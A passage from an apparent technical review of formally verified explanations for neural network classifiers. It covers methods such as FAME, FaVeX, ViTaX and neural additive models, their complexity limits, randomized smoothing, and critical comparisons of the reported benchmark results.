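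A failed proof on the small network doesn't carry over to the original network, because two score ranges can overlap even when the true scores never cross. The program therefore runs the original network on every candidate counterexample. If the prediction stays the same, the program restores some neurons and tries again.

In the experiments, the small network began with 10 per cent of the neurons, and each refinement added another 10 per cent. After a success, the program kept the same network size for the next pixel. Going back to a smaller network would rarely have helped, because the region grows with every freed pixel. If the verifier settles every check on the full network, the result is the same minimal explanation that the plain loop finds when it tests the pixels in the same order. Settling every check is harder here than in the VeriX+ tests, because the digit and traffic sign networks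 had sigmoid neurons. Unlike ReLU neurons, these don't divide the problem into finitely many linear cases.

| Pictures | Full network only: seconds | With smaller networks: seconds | Time limit: seconds | Full network only: pixels at the limit | With smaller networks: pixels at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
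| Traffic signs | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

The time fell by 41 per cent for digits, 36 per cent for photographs and 56 per cent for traffic signs. An explanation of a traffic sign still took almost three hours, down from six and a half. But users can stop the program at any time and keep a true explanation, because the pixels it hasn't reached are still fixed. The last two columns show how large the explanation was when the program reached the time limit.

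The time saved depends on how much faster the verifier runs on a smaller network. For traffic signs, the average query took 1.9 seconds with 10 per cent of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90 per cent. For photographs, query times stopped rising at about half the neurons, which may be why the method saved the least time on photographs. These networks are far larger than those in the VeriX+ tests. The photograph network's convolutional layers pass 32,768 values to the next layer.

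### Freeing many pixels with one calculation

A good order requires some idea of which pixels matter, but the explanation is supposed to show that. FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, chooses batches of pixels without a fixed order.

To free a batch of pixels at once, FAME needs a guarantee that covers their combined effect. Testing each pixel separately isn't enough, because pixels that are harmless alone can change the prediction together, as x₁ and x₃ do in the three-input network. A program can, however, safely fix all at once the pixels that change the prediction on their own.

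Linear bounds provide one. For each rival class, bound propagation produces a weighted sum of the features that is always at least as large as the rival's lead over the predicted class. If the bound is tight enough, this sum is negative for the original picture, and its distance from zero is a budget. Each free feature can raise the sum by at most a fixed amount, which is its cost. In a weighted sum, costs simply add up, so a batch is safe if

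total cost of the batch for rival i ≤ budget for rival i, for every rival i

In the three-input network, suppose that each feature can change by up to 0.9 but has to stay between 0 and 1. The linear bound on the margin is then

y ≥ 13/9 · (x₁ − x₃) + 1/18

At the input (1, 1, 0), the right-hand side is 1.5, which is the budget. Lowering x₁ by 0.9 uses 1.3 of it, raising x₃ by 0.9 also uses 1.3, and changing x₂ uses none. FAME can therefore free x₂ together with either x₁ or x₃, but not both, because x₁ and x₃ together would need 2.6. All of this follows from one bound calculation.

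Finding the largest safe batch is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each rival class sets its own limit, and a feature's weight differs from one rival to another. With a single rival, taking the lightest features first is best. With several rivals, the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a simple rule. It calculates each feature's weight as a share of each rival's limit, then adds the feature whose largest share is smallest. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two rivals have limits of 10 and 20.

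| Feature | Cost for the first rival | Cost for the second rival | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| b | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

FAME frees c first and then a, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding b would raise the first total to 12, so b stays fixed. Because FAME checks the totals each time, this greedy rule can't free an unsafe batch, though it can miss the largest safe one. On four networks, one round of the greedy rule left six to nine more pixels in the average explanation than an exact solver did, but ran about ten times as fast.

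FAME has to compute the bounds before choosing which pixels to free. If it let every pixel vary, the bounds could be so loose that no budget remained to free any. It therefore assumes that at most m pixels vary at once, without specifying which ones, and accepts only batches of up to m pixels. It tries different values of m and keeps the largest batch.

FAME then recomputes the bounds with those pixels free and up to m others varying. Suppose the first round freed 200 pixels. The region in which those 200 and any 100 others vary is smaller than the region in which any 300 vary, so the new bounds are tighter and FAME can often free more pixels. When it can't find another batch, it tests the remaining pixels in smaller groups or one at a time with the same kind of bound.

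As with any incomplete verifier, the resulting explanation is true but may contain unnecessary pixels. A user who wants a minimal explanation can have VeriX+ finish with the exact verifier Marabou. The following averages come from tests on the digit and traffic sign networks that the VeriX+ team trained.

| Network | VeriX+ alone: pixels | VeriX+ alone: seconds | FAME alone: pixels | FAME alone: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
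|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

On the convolutional traffic sign network, FAME took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, and produced slightly smaller explanations. Running VeriX+ on FAME's explanations took about two more minutes and removed no pixels on average, so it only added evidence that each remaining pixel was needed.

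FAME's gain in speed is consistent but its gain in size is not, although Boumazouza and colleagues claim that both are. On the fully connected traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were larger, at about 333 pixels against 313. VeriX+ could hardly reduce them, because they were already close to minimal, though not the smallest possible. For the same network, FAME's explanations averaged only 243 pixels after a single round, and this difference is unexplained. Further rounds can only shrink an explanation by freeing more pixels, so the averages of 243 and 333 may cover different pictures.

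### Comparing results from different papers

These numbers are comparable only within one table. Both teams tested VeriX+ on the same fully connected digit network with the same ε, but Wu and colleagues report an average explanation size of 180 pixels and Boumazouza and colleagues report 280. FAME's 225 pixels is an improvement on the second figure but not on the first. The times also differ, partly because one team used a workstation with AMD processors and the other used an Apple M2 Pro.

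Small differences in ε also have a large effect on the size of explanations. When Bassan and colleagues raised ε from 0.007 to 0.012 on their digit network, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. They also explained a convolutional network for the taxiway task in an average of 36 seconds, whereas the VeriX team had reported 8,815 seconds for the same design. Smaller networks probably explain some of that difference, but the two teams also used different verifiers.

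### Giving the solver less to do

Bounds can also help a program that relies on an exact solver. Gomes and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver, and each undecided neuron adds a switch to the solver's problem. Before calling the solver, their program tentatively frees the next feature and computes interval bounds. If the bounds prove the claim, the feature stays free and the program skips the solver. Otherwise, the program uses the bounds to remove switches and tighten the limits on the other neurons.

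In the three-input network, interval bounds show that when x₂ and x₃ vary together, h₁ and h₂ pass on their inputs unchanged and h₃ is always 0. The bounds can't prove that x₂ and x₃ may vary together, but they leave the solver a linear problem without any switches, which it can solve immediately.

Gomes and colleagues compared this with the original procedure, which calls the solver for every feature. Both return the same minimal explanations. The table shows the total time for all inputs in each test.

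| Network | Inputs explained | Original: seconds | With bounds: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel digits, 3 layers of 8 neurons | 180 | 187 | 189 |
| 64-pixel digits, 6 layers of 12 neurons | 180 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST digits, 4 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST digits, 6 layers of 8 neurons | 20 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The largest saving was 89 per cent, but on some of the smallest networks the extra calculations took longer than the solver calls they replaced. In the last row, the solver accounted for only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds. The program spent nearly all the rest computing bounds and rewriting constraints, so a faster implementation could probably save much more. All the networks had fewer than 100 neurons. Interval bounds become looser with every layer, so it is unclear how well they would work on much larger networks.

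Another option is to choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs, like the pneumonia model with one curve per feature. A verifier can examine each small network separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that explaining such a model takes only a logarithmic number of queries, while general methods need a linear or even exponential number. These models could suit credit scoring or medical records, but they are a poor fit for photographs, where a pixel means little without its neighbours.

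### The largest networks explained so far

FAME can explain at least one network on which exact methods fail. Boumazouza and colleagues tried it on ResNet-2B, a photograph classifier with a few thousand neurons, taken from the verification competition. The network has residual connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. When pixels could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, the exact version of VeriX+ kept running out of time or memory.

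One round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, because the bounds were too loose after so many layers. Repeated rounds freed 476 pixels in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, leaving 548 in the explanation. The paper's appendix reports only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, which adds final tests of individual pixels. Extra tests can't reduce the number of freed pixels, so the two averages may cover different pictures. Verified explanations weren't previously possible for this network, but these aren't very informative, since they cover just over half or just over three quarters of the photograph, depending on which figure is used.

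De Palma and colleagues published a program called FaVeX at the ECOOP conference in 2026 that can handle larger networks. It works on the digit and photograph networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons for which the plain loop had found no counterexamples.

When the verifier stops without an answer for a pixel, FaVeX labels the pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in all later checks, whereas the plain loop fixes it permanently. Letting unknown pixels vary enlarges the region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. At the end, FaVeX returns the pixels with a counterexample and the unknown pixels as separate groups. Fixing both groups guarantees that the prediction doesn't change.

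For example, on the breast cancer network with nine features, the plain loop returns features 6, 7 and 9 but finds a counterexample only for feature 6. FaVeX labels feature 7 as unknown and then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9 as well, so its explanation consists of features 6, 7, 8 and 9.

This explanation is better supported but larger, and feature 8 doesn't need to be in it. The plain loop had already proved that feature 8 can vary if feature 7 stays fixed. The counterexample for feature 8 exists only because FaVeX let feature 7 vary too. The example also conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier can't free any further feature by itself. A counterexample from FaVeX is therefore evidence that a feature can matter in combination with the unknown ones, but it doesn't prove that the explanation needs that feature.

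FaVeX also saves time by reusing earlier work, since each check usually differs from the previous one by a single pixel. If the verifier had to split two neurons into three cases for one proof, it starts the next proof from the same three cases. This is safe because the cases still cover every possibility. When FaVeX searches for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous check and varies only the new pixel. It also tests pixels in batches, with a tenth of the usual time limit, but switches permanently to testing single pixels as soon as a pixel fails on its own. De Palma and colleagues say that further long runs of harmless pixels are unlikely after that point.

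For one digit, with an ε of 0.25, FaVeX found counterexamples for a small group of pixels, which De Palma and colleagues interpret as a recognisable change into another digit. The plain loop did not reveal this change. But FaVeX freed only four more pixels, so the full explanation still covered a large part of the picture. These networks also had certified training, which makes proofs easier, so an ordinary network with as many neurons would probably be harder to explain.

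## Why exact guarantees are costly and what can replace them

Better bounds and fewer queries have made verified explanations faster to compute, but no known method is fast on every network. Complexity theory, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with its size, gives good reason to think none exists. A fast method therefore has to give a weaker guarantee or work only on certain kinds of network.

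### Why a single check can take so long

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this region contain a counterexample?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. An NP-complete problem is one in NP into which every other NP problem can be translated in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

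Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. They translated a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can test this clause:

h = ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

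The neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause can add up the failures, so a verifier that determines whether the total can be 0 also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

The translation works only if every feature is exactly or nearly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the values in between by requiring max(0, t − x) + max(0, x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t for each feature x, where t is a small number. But this is true for every x from 0 to 1, so the condition excludes none of those values. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 would work, because that expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired the proof in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

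NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size. Many real queries are much easier, so verifiers can settle the aircraft collision queries in seconds.

### Why the smallest explanation is harder to find

Checking a claim that ten named features explain a prediction takes a verifier query, which is itself hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that deciding whether an explanation exists within a given size limit is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if a computer could get the answer to any NP question in one step. Researchers generally believe that this class is larger than NP.

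The feature-by-feature loop needs only one check per feature because it finds a minimal explanation, not necessarily the smallest one. Finding the smallest one may require considering whole sets of features, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten pixels from a digit picture.

Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no features that can take either value when not fixed. In the table, "P" means that a polynomial-time method exists. A perceptron is a network without hidden neurons, and the decision diagrams generalise decision trees.

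| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features an explanation? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there an explanation with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features fixed get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

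coNP is the class of problems where a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly, as a "yes" answer does in NP. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. ReLU networks are the hardest or joint hardest in every row. But finding a smallest explanation is hard even for a decision tree, which people can read.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The results in the table stand because their proofs don't use the hypothesis, and P versus NP is still open, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) notes. Arguments that exponential time is unavoidable usually relied on the hypothesis and can no longer do so, although their conclusions may still be true, according to Computational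 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation doesn't help verifiers in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm, by Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

### Accepting a small failure rate

An obvious way to pay less is to let the explanation fail occasionally. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features S δ-relevant if

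P( class(x′) = class(x), given that x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S ) ≥ δ

where the other features take random values. With δ = 0.95, the prediction has to hold for at least 95 per cent of those values.

Allowing exceptions makes the exact problem harder. A single counterexample refutes the claim that an explanation always holds, but to refute the claim that it holds in at least 95 per cent of cases, a program has to count the exceptions. For logical circuits, which can be written as neural networks, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP. NP corresponds to the search over sets, and PP to the counting. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), researchers assume that this class is significantly harder than NP.

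The counting takes much less computation if an estimate is good enough. Wäldchen and colleagues let the program give either answer when the true probability is slightly below δ. About 35,000 random samples are then enough to distinguish a probability of 95 per cent from one of 93 per cent, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, however large the network is.

Sampling doesn't help with the search. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive number. The whole input is already within a factor of d, so no polynomial-time method can guarantee a much better result.

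Even a minimal set is hard to find, because fixing one more feature can make the prediction less certain. Suppose an inspection model passes a product if both of its parts are blue or neither is, and each part comes in ten equally common colours. For a product with two blue parts, the chance that the verdict stays the same is

- 100 per cent with both colours fixed,
- 10 per cent with one colour fixed,
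- 82 per cent with neither fixed.

If δ is 0.8, the usual loop starts with both features and returns both because it can drop neither, even though the empty set also passes.

The remaining option is the kind of guarantee that Anchors gives, with the same limits. With high confidence, the prediction stays the same for at least 95 per cent of inputs drawn from a specified distribution.

### Explaining many predictions at once

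Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that the problem can become easier when an explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. In their definition, a set of features is a global explanation if the probability in the definition above, averaged over all inputs x, is at least δ.

In the inspection example, two random products get the same verdict about 70 per cent of the time. The figure rises to 82 per cent if they share the colour of one part and to 100 per cent if they share both colours. Fixing another feature can lower the probability for a single input, but Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that it never lowers the average, so the loop works again. With δ = 0.8, it drops one colour, can't drop the other, and returns a minimal global explanation with one feature.

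This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, if the average covers only a fixed dataset, because the program only has to run the model on every record and count. Finding a minimal set for a single prediction remains NP-hard in both cases.

The smallest global explanation is harder to find, but a program can find one reasonably close to it in size. If the features are independent and the dataset is fixed, the program can build a global contrastive explanation by adding the most useful feature at each step. The result is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of records. For single predictions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

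These results are of limited use to a refused loan applicant, because the figure for her own case could be much lower than the 95 per cent average, and a count over past records proves nothing about new ones. The definition also works poorly when values rarely repeat. If every record has a different income, fixing the income leaves only one matching record, so income alone scores 100 per cent even if the model ignores it. Grouping incomes into ranges avoids this, but someone has to choose the ranges.

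### Smoothing the network

Smoothing gives a guarantee without exceptions, but for a different classifier. The program adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if this class has a share of at least p, with p above one half, it stays the most common as long as

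√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ) < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

To get an explanation, a program can fix the chosen features and add noise only to the others. No combination of changes to those other features within the limit can alter the smoothed prediction. If the limit is 0.58 and 400 free pixels all change by the same amount, each can change by up to 0.029. The program never analyses the network's neurons, so the method also works on networks far too large for a verifier.

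The guarantee applies only to the smoothed network, and the original may change its answer after a much smaller disturbance. The user therefore has to deploy the smoothed version, which is slower because every prediction takes many runs, and usually less accurate because noise hides detail. The program also estimates p from samples, so there is a small probability, chosen in advance, that the guarantee is wrong. If the noise affects only the free features, each choice of fixed features creates a slightly different smoothed classifier.

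Another kind of smoothing hides features at random. Suppose each feature is visible in only 5 per cent of runs, and the network's scores lie between 0 and 1. Changing one feature can then move each class's average score by at most 0.05, so the top class's lead over any other class falls by at most 0.1. If the lead is 0.8, any seven features can take any values without changing the prediction. But in each run the network sees only about a twentieth of the input.

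Some smoothing methods certify a different property, the stability of the explanation. *Pixel-Level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) proves that small changes to a picture don't alter which pixels a smoothed attribution map marks as important. It doesn't show that those pixels are enough for the prediction.

### Networks that output their own explanation

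Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, move the search for a small set into training. Their network outputs a class together with a score for every feature, and the features whose scores exceed a threshold are its explanation. During training, the network also runs on a second version of the input, in which these features keep their values and the others change. Training minimises

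prediction error + λ · (disagreement between the two runs) + ξ · (size of the explanation)

where λ and ξ set how much the last two terms count. The developer chooses how the other features change. They can take fixed replacement values, random values, or values that a search has picked to upset the prediction.

After training, producing an explanation takes a single run of the network. In the reported experiments, the explanations are small and usually hold, and the networks predict about as well as ordinary ones. But training only makes it likely that a set is sufficient. No explanation comes with a proof, and the search for harmful changes can miss some.

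Using the same network to choose the features and to predict from them creates another risk. If the replacement values are fixed, the network could learn a code in which keeping one particular bright pixel means "cat". That pixel would then be enough for the prediction under those replacements, but a person would learn nothing about cats from it.

If a network is small enough to verify, a user can still get the exact guarantee. One query tests whether the proposed set is a verified explanation. If a 20-pixel set passes, the user can make it minimal with 20 more queries, whereas the loop would need 784 for a digit image. If the set fails, the user knows not to rely on it.

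### Additive models

Neural additive models, which give each feature its own small network, keep the full guarantee but restrict the score to a sum:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the sign of the score F decides the prediction. Since the features don't interact, the most that each can lower F doesn't depend on the others, so the largest possible total decrease is the sum of these amounts.

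The algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* first ranks the features by how much each can lower the score. For each feature's small network, a verifier finds a range that contains the largest possible drop and keeps halving it until the features' ranges no longer overlap, so the exact amounts aren't needed. This step can run in parallel for all features. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the point in the ranking at which the features must stay fixed.

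In the earlier feature-order example, four features could lower a lead of 1 by at most 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. This algorithm checks the two weakest together, then the three weakest, and leaves only the fourth fixed.

As in that example, the result is always a smallest explanation. Replacing a feature in a valid explanation with a more influential one leaves less room for the score to fall, so the explanation remains valid. Therefore, if some set of k features is enough, the k most influential features are also enough.

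The table compares the method with the ordinary loop, which finds only minimal explanations. The loop went through the features either in their listed order or in an order based on sensitivity.

| Dataset | Additive method: features | Additive method: seconds | Loop, listed order: features | Loop, listed order: seconds | Loop, by sensitivity: features | Loop, by sensitivity: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
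| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 | 16.6 | 635 | 16.3 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 | 12.4 | 474 | 3.8 | 408 |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 5.6 | 318 | 15.6 | 146 | 9.5 | 250 |

For the breast cancer predictions, the method produced explanations that were three quarters smaller, in a small fraction of the time. But on the loan data it was slower than the loop in either order, because ranking the features also takes time.

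People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve, but the same study shows that this can mislead them. When the researchers replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, an explanation took five to seven seconds. But the samples missed peaks and dips in the curves, so only 31 per cent of the explanations on the credit data and 25 per cent on the loan data passed verification.

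The restriction that makes this guarantee exact also prevents the model from representing interactions. The "refuse" score of the lender's network in the first section contains max(0, x₂ − x₁), so the effect of missed payments depends on the length of the account history, and no sum of separate curves can reproduce the score.

### Bringing interactions back

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows some of the small networks to take several features. It proves that finding a smallest explanation is then Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for a general network, even if each small network takes at most a fixed number of features. The paper describes this as requiring exponentially many verifier queries, but Σ₂ᵖ-hardness supports a slightly weaker claim, that a polynomial number is not enough under the usual assumptions.

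Their first way around this is to define an explanation more strictly. Suppose one small network takes x₁ and x₂, another takes x₂ and x₃, and the prediction is class A if their outputs sum to more than 0. With x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1, the outputs are as follows:

| x₂ | First network | Second network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The total is positive either way, so {x₁, x₃} is a verified explanation. The stricter definition allows x₂ to take a different value in each small network. Both networks can then output −2, for a total of −4, so the method rejects this set. Interval bounds also ignore the fact that features are shared.

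In return, a verifier can examine each small network separately and bound the loss for every combination of free features in it. An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest explanation whose total loss leaves the prediction unchanged, once using optimistic bounds and once using pessimistic bounds. If the two answers differ in size, the verifier tightens the bounds and the solver runs again. The resulting explanation is valid in the ordinary sense, but a smaller one may exist.

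The second way restricts the model. Features belong to the same group if a chain of interactions connects them, so different groups share no features. If the algorithm treats each group as a single unit, the stricter definition and the ordinary one therefore coincide, and the result is a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense. The groups have to be small, because a group of s features has 2ˢ combinations to examine.

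Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine datasets, using models with pairwise interactions and ε = 0.1. The table gives the average explanation size for five of these datasets, as a percentage of all features. The values labeled "Loop" are from the better of the two feature orders on the same model.

| Dataset | All pairs: stricter definition | All pairs: loop | Small groups: new method | Small groups: loop |
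|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| German credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
| HELOC | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| California housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |

The stricter definition gave the smallest explanations on only four of the nine datasets, while the small-group method did so on all nine, as the theory requires. A time limit may partly explain some of the largest differences. On HELOC with all pairs, the loop averaged almost exactly 3,600 seconds in both orders, which suggests that many runs stopped after an hour with features still untested. The small-group method was faster than the loop on seven datasets and slower on California housing and diabetes.

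Restricting the model to small groups lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points on any dataset compared with the models that used all pairs, and on HELOC accuracy rose from 72.5 to 74.1 per cent. Refaeli and colleagues also report that models with interactions are much more accurate than purely additive ones.

Larger interactions soon make the proofs hard to compute again. On bicycle rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6 per cent with pairs to 91.8 with triples and about 93 with sets of four, as the largest permitted group grew from four features to six. The program finished every explanation for pairs and triples but had much more difficulty with sets of four.

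## Making verified explanations meaningful and useful to people

A verified explanation of a digit is typically a scatter of about 180 pixels, many of them black. Even if the proof is correct, these pixels may not help a person understand why the network classified the digit as a 2. People can interpret larger areas of a picture more easily than scattered pixels. In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) showed 20 people only the areas of a picture that LIME or a human had picked as decisive for its label. Participants named the object 76 per cent of the time when the label was correct and 19 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

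### Asking about the dangerous mistake

VeriX keeps a pixel fixed if letting it vary could change the prediction to any other class. For a stop sign, the easiest class to reach may be "no passing", so the explanation mostly reflects what separates those two signs. But it would be far more dangerous for a car to misread the stop sign as "60 km/h". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a program that lets the user specify which misclassification they are concerned about.

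Let y be the predicted class, t the class the user is worried about, and A a set of features. The network is "targeted ε-robust" for A if

lowest f_y(x′) > highest f_t(x′)

over all inputs x′ in which the features in A change by at most ε and every other feature keeps its value. The lowest score for y and the highest score for t may come from different inputs, so the condition is slightly stricter than it needs to be.

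This reverses the usual definition, because the features in A are the ones that vary. The result is an "even if" statement, which philosophers call a semifactual. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model rates a loan applicant a good risk, and the rating will not become "bad risk" even if two named features change by up to 10 per cent in any combination.

To choose A, ViTaX computes the gradient of t's score with respect to each feature and ranks the features from most to least sensitive. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked features that meets the condition. A safe set stays safe when features are removed, so ViTaX can use binary search, which takes about 10 checks for an image of a digit, compared with 784 for VeriX.

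For example, suppose that the score for "stop" is 1 higher than the score for "60 km/h", and that five pixels can raise the "60 km/h" score by at most 0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. ViTaX returns the first two, because together they can raise it by only 0.95, while the first three can raise it by 1.35. Keeping those two pixels the same doesn't prevent the classification from changing to "60 km/h", because the other three can raise the score by 1.1. Readers could easily think it does if they take the two pixels for an ordinary verified explanation.

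Wang and colleagues measured how often this matters by keeping the pixels in A fixed and replacing all the others with pixels from pictures of class t, 500 times per picture. The network predicted a class other than t in 97 per cent of the trials with digits, but in only 70 per cent of those with traffic signs.

The next table gives averages over correctly classified test pictures. Fidelity measures how much the worst allowed change to the highlighted pixels raises t's score, relative to the predicted class's original score. It includes a penalty if other classes end up scoring above t. Wang and colleagues adapted Anchors for the comparison.

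| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Digits: fidelity | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds | Signs: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 | 0.56 | 31 | 47 | 0.78 |
| VeriX | 472 | 700 | 0.16 | 765 | 1,536 | 0.10 |
| Anchors (adapted) | 42 | 4 | 0.11 | 75 | 9 | 0.57 |

ViTaX is much faster than VeriX. Its higher fidelity is expected, because it picks pixels for their effect on t, which VeriX does not take into account. The two methods' pixel counts are not comparable, because VeriX counts pixels that must stay fixed and ViTaX counts pixels that may vary.

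Wang and colleagues treat a smaller A as a better explanation, but a smaller A also means that fewer pixels can safely change. When they replaced an exact verifier with a faster one that can prove less, the average size of A fell from 130 pixels to 111. By their measure the explanations improved, although the verifier had proved less about the network.

ViTaX's pictures are the best argument for the method, and people can understand them because they know which question each one answers. When the user asks why a 4 is not a 9, ViTaX highlights the gap at the top, where a stroke would close the loop. For a "straight ahead" sign, it highlights one side of the arrow's shaft if the user asks about "turn right" and the other side if the user asks about "turn left", in each case where the new arrowhead would appear.

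The guarantee covers only the chosen mistake, so a network that provably won't misclassify a sign as "60 km/h" may still misclassify it as "no passing". The user also has to choose ε without help from the program.

For larger networks, with up to 694,000 weights, Wang and colleagues switched to a method called CP-Star and got each explanation in about a minute. These results are probably estimates rather than proofs. For CP-Star, they cite a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. On a small digit network, CP-Star also approved slightly more pixels on average than the exact verifier did (130.3 against 129.7), which a sound method could not do on the same pictures.

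VeriX could target the one rival class that matters without the reversed definition, by checking only that class. For a digit, this would cut the queries per check from nine to one. The result would be a set of pixels that, while fixed, provably keeps the prediction from changing from "stop" to "60 km/h". In the five-pixel example, that set has three pixels.

### Concepts in place of pixels

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) keep the logic of verified and contrastive explanations but replace pixels with concepts such as "harbour" or "forest".

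An image classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a final part called the head picks the class. Many researchers believe that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of embeddings. One method finds the direction for "harbour" using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in one shared space. It averages CLIP's embeddings of dozens of captions such as "a photo of a harbour". A linear map, fitted on training pictures, translates between the classifier's embeddings and CLIP's.

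The program can then erase a concept by changing the embedding as little as possible until nothing of it points in that concept's direction. If the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, erasing concept c from embedding z gives

r = z − (c · z) c

For instance, if z = (0.8, 0.6) and "harbour" is the direction (1, 0), erasing "harbour" from the embedding leaves (0, 0.6). When concept directions overlap, a longer formula removes one concept and keeps the others at the same strength.

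A set of concepts explains a prediction if the class stays the same no matter which other concepts the program erases. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the class when erased. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction.

If an explanation contains ten of 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁰ ways to erase concepts from the other 290. Canizales and colleagues cover these cases without a verifier by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If that holds, the hardest case is the one in which all 290 are erased, and running the head once on that case is enough to cover the rest.

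This shortcut is provably valid under the assumption, but the assumption often fails. One test took the most widely shared explanations for several groups of pictures and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of the tests, depending on the network and the group. So when the method reports that some concepts are sufficient, it has usually checked one case and generalised from it.

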